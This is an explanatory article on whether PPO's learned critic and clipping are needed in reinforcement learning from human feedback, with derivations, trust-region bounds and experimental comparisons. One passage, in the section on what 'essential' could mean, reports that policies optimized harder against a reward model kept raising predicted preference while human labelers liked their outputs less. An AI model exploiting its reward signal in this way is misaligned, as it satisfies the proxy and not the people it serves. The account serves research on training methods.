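# Are PPO's variance reduction and update limits essential in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

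## What does PPO do in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher with that network. In the papers that made RLHF known, the algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO has two safeguards, a learned critic that makes the training signal less noisy and clipping that limits how far one round of training can change the model. Since 2023, several researchers have argued that neither is needed to train a language model on human preferences.

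RLHF is now only part of what developers do to a model after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether the final answer is correct. PPO and its simpler rivals can be used in both kinds of reinforcement learning, but the original argument was about human preferences, and so is most of what follows.

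### The three stages

Most later work starts from the method used to train InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models fine-tuned from GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method's three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This stage used about 13,000 training prompts.

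The second stage produces the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking down into pairs. The network that learns from the pairs is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response of a pair and $y_l$ for the other. Training minimizes

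$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 0.7 means odds of about two to one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, only the differences between scores mean anything here: adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions as they were. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

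In the third stage people drop out of the loop. The language model writes responses to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the language model's weights. From here on the language model in training is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, meaning a probability distribution over responses (or over the next token) that depends on weights $\theta$. The aim is to maximize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

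The first term is the expected reward. The second, the KL penalty, is a charge for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself generates, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. Maximizing $J$ therefore amounts to maximizing an adjusted reward for each response:

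$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A worked figure gives a sense of the size of the charge. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set $\beta$ to 0.05, and their largest policy finished at a divergence of 14 from its starting point. The average charge was thus 0.7, the score gap at which the reward model predicts a two-to-one preference. For InstructGPT $\beta$ was 0.02. (The main InstructGPT models also had a third term in the objective, for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which plays no part in the argument over PPO.)

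### Text generation as a decision problem

PPO requires a problem defined by states, actions and rewards. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, which the policy samples from its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in the Llama models, for instance). The next state is the old one with the new token appended. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same text, whereas a robot that repeats a motor command may end up somewhere different each time. The only randomness in generating a response therefore comes from the policy's sampling.

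The reward model scores only complete responses, so its reward comes at the last token, and earlier tokens receive only the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues applied no discount, so the final reward counts in full for the first token. InstructGPT responses could be about a thousand tokens long, so a single score could be used to evaluate as many as a thousand actions.

Another setup treats the whole response as one action. Ouyang and colleagues describe their environment as a "bandit", a problem with one choice and one payoff. The model responds to a prompt, receives a reward, and the episode ends. They still trained with PPO, which works on individual tokens. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case against PPO on this mismatch.

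### The policy gradient

How can training improve $J$ when nobody can differentiate through the act of sampling a response? The answer is an identity from calculus, and the derivation, which Lambert gives at greater length, takes only a few lines. For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ by $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and so

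$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The sum over an astronomical number of responses has become an average, and a handful of sampled responses can estimate an average. (The KL charge inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but its extra contribution is a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which equals the gradient of the total probability. That total is always one, so its gradient is zero.)

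The same fact permits a useful subtraction. Take any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response, a *baseline*, and use $R-b$ in place of $R$. The expected gradient stays exactly the same. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the estimate from one sampled response is

$$\hat g=\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),$$

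with $s_t$ the prompt plus the tokens before $y_t$. This is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992 and which remains the plainest of the policy-gradient methods. Each update makes every token of a response more likely if the response beat the baseline, and less likely if it fell short.

In practice, subtracting the baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its average. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 5 and 6. Without a baseline, training makes both more likely, the second by slightly more, and the difference between them only shows over many samples. With a baseline of 5.5, training makes the first less likely and the second more likely from the start.

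PPO keeps this structure but changes two parts. It replaces $R-b$, which is the same for every token in a response, with a separate *advantage* for each token, which estimates how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted at that point. It also changes the rest of the formula so that one batch of responses can be used for several updates.

### Three policies and two distances

The policy gradient averages over responses sampled from the current policy, which are called *on-policy*. A single gradient step changes the weights, so the old responses are now, strictly speaking, *off-policy*, because they came from an earlier version of the model. Pure REINFORCE would discard them and sample new ones.

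That is wasteful, and Schulman and colleagues wanted to get more out of each batch. They noted that taking repeated steps with the ordinary policy gradient on the same data is "not well-justified" and often leads to destructively large updates. PPO therefore works in rounds. The policy generates a batch of responses, training takes several gradient steps on that batch, and then the next round begins with new responses. The version of the model that generated the batch is the *rollout policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$; many papers call it the old policy or the behavior policy. To allow for the mismatch, PPO weights each token by its *probability ratio*,

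$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it and has probability 0.13 now, its ratio is 1.3. Every ratio is one at the first gradient step of a round. The ratios spread out over later steps, and clipping removes a token from the gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction.

In the early language-model work, the data did not get very stale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took four gradient steps on each batch in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The InstructGPT researchers split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once, so the last minibatch trained a policy that had been updated seven times since generating it.

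There are then three models that all began as the same network, and two separate distances between them.

| Model | When its weights change | What keeps the current policy near it |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | At every gradient step | |
| Rollout policy | Once a round, when it takes over the current weights | Clipping |
| Reference model | Never | The KL penalty |

A limit on how far the policy can move from the rollout policy is called a *trust region*. The limit resets each round, so it doesn't bound the total movement across rounds. Training InstructGPT took 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or about 500 rounds, and 500 small moves in the same direction can take the policy far from the reference model. A policy can also stay close to the reference model and still change sharply within a round.

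The literature sometimes confuses the limit on distance from the rollout policy with the limit on distance from the reference model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) says that KL penalties hold the policy within the "trust region" of the supervised model, which applies the name of the first limit to the second. The two are easy to confuse because the original PPO paper also tests a variant that replaces clipping with a KL penalty, and that penalty measures distance from the rollout policy. When someone reports that training went well without a trust region, it is worth checking which limit they removed, because the KL penalty to the reference model was often still in place.

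### Four models in memory

Reinforcement learning on a language model requires at least the policy and something to score its responses. The KL penalty also requires a reference model, and PPO requires a critic. In the common setup that *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes, the policy and the reference model both start as copies of the supervised model, and the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. Training doesn't need a fifth model for the rollout policy, because it can store the probabilities that policy gave to the tokens it generated.

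Two of the four models, the reference model and the reward model, are frozen. The policy and the critic are trained, which takes several times as much memory per model because gradients and the optimizer's running averages must be stored for every weight. Removing the critic leaves only one model in training, and the memory saved depends on the critic's size. Stiennon and colleagues made the critic as large as the policy and gave it separate weights, because updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in training. Ouyang and colleagues used a critic of 6 billion parameters even with their policy of 175 billion, so the critic accounted for only a small share of the memory.

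Clipping, by contrast, takes almost no compute. The arguments for dropping it are that the algorithm would be simpler and that clipping may limit useful updates.

### How PPO became the default

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) brought learning from human comparisons into deep reinforcement learning, but it did not use PPO, which was published a month later. Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots, and fitted a reward model to their choices much as Elo ratings are fitted to the results of chess games. They used advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method with a critic, for the games, and trust region policy optimization, PPO's more complicated predecessor, for the robots. They chose policy-gradient methods because the reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, and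 they wanted an algorithm that could cope with a changing reward.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues extended this work to language by training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue text in a given style and to summarize articles. They used an existing implementation of PPO and left most of its settings at their defaults. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues then followed the summarization work's recipe to train models on general instructions, and labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert recalls that when ChatGPT appeared at the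 end of 2022, it was widely understood that OpenAI had used some variant of PPO, and many of the first attempts to reproduce ChatGPT also used one.

These are strong results for RLHF, but they provide little evidence about PPO in particular. The three language papers compared their models with supervised ones, and none of them also trained a model with plain REINFORCE. They established that PPO was good enough, and there was no need to test whether something simpler would have done as well. By the time Ahmadian and colleagues asked that question in 2024, PPO had become, in their word, "canonical".

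### What "essential" could mean

In the strictest sense, a safeguard is essential if training collapses without it, meaning the reward crashes or the policy starts to produce garbage. This sense is the closest to the reason for having a trust region.

In a weaker sense, a safeguard is essential if training without it ends at a lower reward. Experimenters can measure this with little extra computation because the reward model is already running. But the reward model only approximates human judgment, so equal reward does not guarantee responses that people like equally well. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to optimize the same reward model more and more strongly, and found that labelers liked the summaries better at first and then worse, while the predicted preference kept rising. In a third sense, then, a safeguard is essential if training without it produces responses that people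 like less. Testing this requires human judges, or at least an independent automatic one.

The last sense concerns the resources and effort that training requires. A method without a critic saves memory but may need several responses to each prompt to form a good baseline, and a method without clipping may need fresh samples for every update. Tuning also takes effort, and Ahmadian and colleagues give the expertise PPO demands and the computation it requires as their two reasons for seeking an alternative.

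Either the critic or clipping could also be essential without the other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, keeps clipping but has no critic, because it computes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. A result in GRPO's favor is evidence that the critic isn't essential, but it doesn't show whether clipping is.

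## Why does PPO limit how far each update can move the model?

After the first gradient step of each round, PPO trains the policy on responses that an earlier version of it generated. The further the policy moves from that version, the less accurately those responses represent what it would now generate. Clipping is meant to stop training on a token before this mismatch does harm.

### Why old samples mislead

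The probability ratio corrects only for the change in how likely the policy is to choose each token given the text before it. The new policy would also write different preceding text, but the batch still contains that text in the proportions the old policy produced.

Suppose a model opens 99% of its responses with a plain answer and 1% with a joke, and both kinds earn the same reward on average. An update then changes what follows the opening, raising the average reward by 0.1 for responses that open plainly and lowering it by 1 for those that open with a joke. Measured on the old batch, the average reward improves by 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.089. If the same update also makes half of all responses open with a joke, the true change is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.45.

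In principle, one could also correct for the earlier text by multiplying together the ratios of all the tokens before the current one. Over a long response, however, this product can become very large or very small. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and a thousand ratios of 0.99 to about 0.00004, so a few responses would dominate the average. PPO and its predecessor skip this correction and try to keep the resulting error small by keeping the two policies close.

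### The bound behind trust regions

How large can the error get? Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, leaving out the KL penalty to the reference model. Write $L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)$ for the estimate of $J(\pi)$ that takes its states from the rollout policy and its choice of actions from the new one. Then

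$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)-\frac{4\,\xi\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2 .$$

The estimate $L_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the part we can measure from a batch of old samples. At the rollout policy, it equals the true expected reward and has the same gradient, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. The subtracted term shows which steps are small enough.

In that term, $\xi$ is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any action has under the rollout policy, so it measures how much one choice can matter. The distance $\alpha$ is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, so a reward $k$ steps away counts for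 $\gamma^k$ of its size. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards matter for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ steps ahead. This horizon is squared in the bound because a longer horizon gives a change in behavior more time both to reach unfamiliar states and to lose reward there.

The bound is useful because its penalty scales with $\alpha^2$. Halving the size of an update roughly halves the estimated gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so if any gain is available, a small enough step will improve the policy. An algorithm that maximized the right-hand side in every round, with exact advantages, would never make the policy worse.

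This penalty is far too cautious for practical training. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\xi=1$, it multiplies $\alpha^2$ by almost 40,000, and Schulman and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the resulting steps would be very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the rollout policy, averaged over states. Using the average instead of the maximum was a heuristic at the time, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that limiting the average also bounds how far performance can fall.

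### The bound for long responses

RLHF usually has no discount, so $\gamma=1$, the fraction in the bound becomes infinite and the guarantee disappears. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a replacement for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\;\ge\;L'(\pi)-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2,\qquad L'(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

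Here $L'$ is the estimated gain, $\xi$ is now the largest absolute reward, and $D$ is the largest total variation at any token. The factor $T(T-1)$ comes from counting pairs of token positions. The estimate is wrong only when a change to the text so far combines with a change to how the response continues from there. A response of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions, and each pair can contribute an error of at most $4\xi D^2$.

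If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then $\xi=1$, and if no more than 1% of the probability moves at any token, then $D=0.01$. The penalty for a 50-token response is 2 × 50 × 49 × 0.0001 = 0.49. For 1,000 tokens it is about 200. A guarantee that the expected reward won't fall by more than about 200 is worthless, because it can't fall by more than 2 anyway.

A large estimated gain can't restore the guarantee either. The estimated gain is at most $2\xi TD$ by the definition of $L'$, which is 1 for the short response and 20 for the long one. To guarantee any improvement for a 1,000-token response, $D$ would have to be below about 0.001.

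Qi and colleagues also give a version with the penalty $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses. If every one of 1,000 tokens moves by 0.01, this penalty is 40 instead of 200. It is also much smaller when only a few tokens move, which the version based on the maximum can't take into account. But it can only limit how large a loss could be. It can't show that an update is a gain, because the estimated gain is at most $2\xi\bar D$, half the penalty. For long responses, then, the theory gives a reason to expect that small updates are safer, but a usable figure for how small they must be has to come from experiments.

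### The clipped objective

TRPO enforces its limit by solving a constrained optimization problem in every round, which requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues wanted something that ordinary gradient descent could handle. They also wanted it to work with dropout and with networks that share weights between the policy and the critic, neither of which is compatible with TRPO. Their solution was to build the limit into the objective. For a token with advantage $\hat A_t$, PPO maximizes

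$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

averaged over the tokens in the batch. The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of that range. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$ the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table works through a token whose ratio has left the range, once in each direction, for an advantage of +1 and of −1.

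| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the top and bottom rows, the token's probability has already moved in the direction that matches its advantage. The objective uses the clipped value, which small changes in the weights don't affect, so the gradient is zero. In the middle rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that improves one token's probability can worsen another's. Here the objective uses the unclipped value, and the gradient pushes the probability back.

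Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that PPO's clipped objective for each token equals $\min(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \hat A_t+\varepsilon|\hat A_t|)$. Clipping therefore caps how much changing one token's probability can raise the objective, but sets no limit on how much it can lower it.

Without the outer minimum, the gradient would be zero in all four rows, and a token whose probability had moved in the wrong direction would get no correction. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum but kept the clipping, and training failed on all their simulated robot tasks.

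### Why clipping does nothing on the first step

At the first gradient step of a round every ratio equals one, which is inside the clipping range. The gradient of $\rho_t$ at that point is just $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, so the gradient of the objective is

$$\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),$$

the same as in REINFORCE, with the advantage in place of the reward minus a baseline. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out a consequence. The size of the first step depends entirely on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, and nothing in the clipped objective prevents that step from leaving the trust region.

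If training takes only one step per batch, clipping therefore has no effect. It matters in two situations, one of which is when training reuses a batch. In InstructGPT's training, for example, clipping could take effect on every step of a round after the first. The robot experiments of Engstrom and colleagues reused data much more, going through each batch of 2,048 actions ten times.

In the other situation, the samples come from a different policy to begin with. Some systems train on samples from several updates ago, and training can then collapse without a limit. A subtler mismatch arises because developers often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. As Qi and colleagues note, the two programs can give a token different probabilities even when they run the same weights, so some ratios differ from 1 before training has changed the weights.

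### Clipping does not hold the policy in place

Even when a token's own gradient is zero, gradients from other tokens can still change its probability. Wang and colleagues proved that a ratio outside the range will move further out if the gradient from the rest of the batch points that way, which can easily happen when samples are similar. They found this condition in 25% to 45% of a million samples from their benchmark tasks, depending on the task. Optimizers with momentum add to the problem because they keep applying gradients from earlier steps.

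With a nominal upper limit of 1.2, the highest ratios exceeded 4 on all their tasks, and on three tasks more than 30% of the ratios ended up outside the range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reported the same problem on a simulated four-legged robot. PPO performed best there with a setting that should have kept ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, but they ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. The range widened as the researchers made more passes over each batch.

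Even when the ratio stays within its range, the policies may not be close, because the ratio covers only the sampled action. Wang and colleagues also proved that the probabilities of the other actions can still change so much that the KL divergence becomes infinite.

Liu lists several things that keep ratios moderate in practice, which may help explain why PPO works as well as it does. Every round starts with all ratios at one. Noisy advantages can favor an action in one sample and count against it in another. A KL penalty, if there is one, directly discourages large changes. Liu also argues that shared weights restrain the ratios, because samples with opposite advantages pull against each other, whereas Wang and colleagues argue that sharing weights pushes ratios outward. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends on the batch. When Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO on a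 simulated humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit while the average KL divergence remained low, so a well-tuned PPO can stay within a trust region on average even when some ratios fall outside the clipping range.

Theorists have not closed this gap. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence proof that covers clipping, a learned critic and repeated use of each batch together. However, the proof assumes that the KL divergence from the rollout policy stays within a separate budget at every step, rather than deriving this limit from clipping, and the guarantee does not extend to unrestricted neural networks.

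### Removing clipping from simulated robots

The original evidence for clipping looks strong. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty to the rollout policy averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

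That comparison tried different clipping ranges and penalty strengths but held the other settings fixed. An update without a limit may need a smaller learning rate, and Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate for it. They also separated the effect of clipping from the effects of other details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards, initializing the networks in a particular way and lowering the learning rate over time. The table gives the average rewards, each from at least 80 trained agents.

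| Method | Limit on updates | Implementation details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, core only | Clipping | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | None | Chosen by search | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | Average KL | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with details | Average KL | Chosen by search | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

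PPO performed better without clipping than without the implementation details on all three tasks, so the details contributed more than clipping, the safeguard PPO is known for. They also explain much of PPO's lead over TRPO. When TRPO uses them too, PPO's lead shrinks on two tasks and TRPO does better on the third.

The comparison with full PPO is less one-sided. Removing clipping reduced the reward by 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper, and made little difference on Humanoid. The version without clipping also had an advantage, because the researchers searched for its best combination of details but gave full PPO the standard one. The best combinations used learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than full PPO's. A smaller learning rate also limits how far the policy moves in a round, so these runs still restrained the updates. They show that careful tuning can provide most of the benefit of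 clipping, but they don't show that updates need no limit.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, called clipping indispensable. Their agents failed on all tasks without it, and also when $\varepsilon$ was loosened to 0.6. They got better results than PPO on most tasks by making the limit stricter, with a term that pushes the policy back once its KL divergence from the rollout policy gets too large.

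Sun and colleagues' method helps reconcile the two findings. They dropped clipping, measured the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ after each pass over the batch, and ended the round when it exceeded 0.25. This did better than PPO on most of their harder tasks, including several with simulated humanoids. Their method is still a trust region. The average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is exactly twice the average total variation, so their rule limits the kind of distance used in the theory across the batch as a whole. Researchers have since trained language models without clipping too, as in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

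### Rare tokens and common tokens

Clipping has another weakness in language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point. The total variation at a token is half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over all the tokens that the rollout policy might have chosen, but PPO uses only the value for the token it did choose. Qi and colleagues describe this as a noisy single-sample estimate and argue that it is biased in practice against rare tokens.

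Suppose a token with a positive advantage goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far above 1.2, so clipping removes it from the gradient, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. Now suppose a token with a negative advantage falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its probability has dropped by 19 percentage points, but its ratio is 0.81, just inside the range, so training on it continues.

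This happens because a fixed range for the ratio limits each token's change in proportion to its old probability. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 before clipping takes effect. The rare token above can rise only from 0.0001 to 0.00012. If clipping held exactly, that token would need 26 rounds of rewarded samples to reach 0.01, and the policy would seldom sample it in the early rounds, while its probability was still so low.

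Wang and colleagues noticed this bias in 2019 and warned that clipping can leave the policy stuck with worse actions if the best one starts out unlikely. The problem is more common with a large vocabulary, and the mismatch between the generation and training programs makes it worse. Qi and colleagues found that even when the two programs use identical weights, their probability ratios for rare tokens fluctuate widely, while the total variation stays stable. Clipping can then discard a rare token even when the policy has hardly changed. Both language-model papers tested their replacements for clipping on mathematics problems, where a model may have to discover an unlikely line of reasoning. They did not test whether the bias does as much harm when the reward comes from human preferences.

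## How does PPO reduce the noise in its gradient estimates?

PPO's critic is meant to improve the direction of each update by making the gradient estimate depend less on which responses the policy happened to sample. Clipping has a different role, which is to limit how far an update moves the policy.

### What gradient noise is

A gradient estimate can have two kinds of error, variance and bias. *Variance* is the average squared distance between individual estimates and their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. *Bias* is the difference between that mean and the true gradient. Averaging over more samples reduces variance but not bias.

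Suppose a policy can give only two responses, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 11. The policy has a single weight, the logit $\theta$, and chooses B with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, so the two responses are equally likely at $\theta=0$. The expected reward is $10+\sigma(\theta)$, and its true gradient at $\theta=0$ is 0.25. The table shows what REINFORCE would estimate from one sample.

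| Sampled response | Reward | Gradient of its log-probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| B | 11 | +0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

Both columns of estimates average 0.25, the true gradient, so neither is biased. Without a baseline, the standard deviation is 5.25, which is 21 times the gradient, and half of all samples have the wrong sign. Averaging 441 samples would reduce the typical error to 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, the standard deviation is 0, so a single sample gives the exact gradient.

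Almost all of the noise comes from the 10 points that both responses share. Reward models are trained only on the differences between scores, so those 10 points carry no information about preferences. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation would be 0.25 even without a baseline.

For any baseline $b$, the standard deviation in this example is $|10.5-b|/2$. A baseline of 10 works nearly as well as 10.5, while a baseline of 30 is worse than using no baseline. A baseline of 10.5 removes all the noise only because the example is so small. With many possible responses and billions of weights, no single number cancels all the noise.

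### Why a baseline adds no bias

Like a constant, a baseline $b(s_t)$ that depends on the prompt and the text so far leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Averaged over the tokens $v$ that the policy might choose next, the subtracted term is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)=b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)=b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

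The proof requires only that $b$ not depend on which token the policy picks. If we instead used each response's own reward as its baseline, every gradient estimate would be zero, so the estimates would have no variance but the policy would not change.

The result also holds for later steps in a round, as long as the probability ratio weights each token. It does not hold with clipping, because a different baseline can change the sign of the advantage, and that sign determines whether a token stops contributing when its ratio is too high or too low.

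### Noise in language models

Reward scales differ from prompt to prompt. When Li, Xu and colleagues (*ReMax*, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25 within one small batch, and still ranged from −8.125 to 7.56 after a full pass over the data. They note that a request for a short story and a question about a capital city produce quite different reward distributions. Without a baseline, the prompts with the largest scores, positive or negative, dominate the update.

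They also trained a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, using REINFORCE with and without a baseline. Without the baseline, the gradients were much larger and the final reward was lower. This is indirect evidence about noise, because they measured gradient size as a proxy for variance, which would have taken too much memory to compute.

Longer responses also make the gradient estimate noisier. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every token in a response by the same number, although many of the tokens may have had little to do with the score. If a good answer contains one clumsy sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too. Training can separate the sentence's effect from that of the rest of the text only by averaging over many responses, some with the sentence and some without. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage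 Estimation* that variance grows with the number of actions because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of those before and after it.

### The critic

PPO's answer is a network that estimates, at every token, how well the response will turn out. Write $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$, including its KL charge. The critic $V_\psi(s_t)$, with weights $\psi$, predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. Training minimizes

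$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i - V_\psi(s_t)\Big)^2,$$

averaged over all tokens in the batch. The prediction that minimizes a squared error is the average outcome. An ideal critic would therefore output the average reward over all the ways in which the current policy might finish the text.

As the policy changes, so do the values the critic has to predict, and it must learn them from a limited number of recent responses. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues put a trust region on their critic as well as on their policy, to keep the critic from overfitting the latest batch. PPO code often has a simpler version. In Lambert's example, an optional setting clips the critic's new prediction to a range around the one it made when the policy generated the response, and the loss uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors.

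Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before training the critic on the new batch. If they trained the critic first and its predictions matched the batch's outcomes exactly, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

The *one-step prediction error* compares the critic's predictions before and after a single token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\psi(s_{t+1}) - V_\psi(s_t).$$

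After the last token, no reward remains to be predicted, so $V_\psi(s_{t+1})$ is zero. If the critic's prediction of the final reward rises from 4 before a token to 5 after it, and the KL penalty is negligible, the error is +1 and the token seems to have helped.

Since a token fully determines the next state, $\delta_t$ would equal the token's true advantage if the critic were perfect, with no noise from later tokens. Real critics are imperfect, so practitioners must decide how much to rely on them.

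### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues made this a matter of degree with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which PPO uses to compute its advantages. Without a discount, the formula is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

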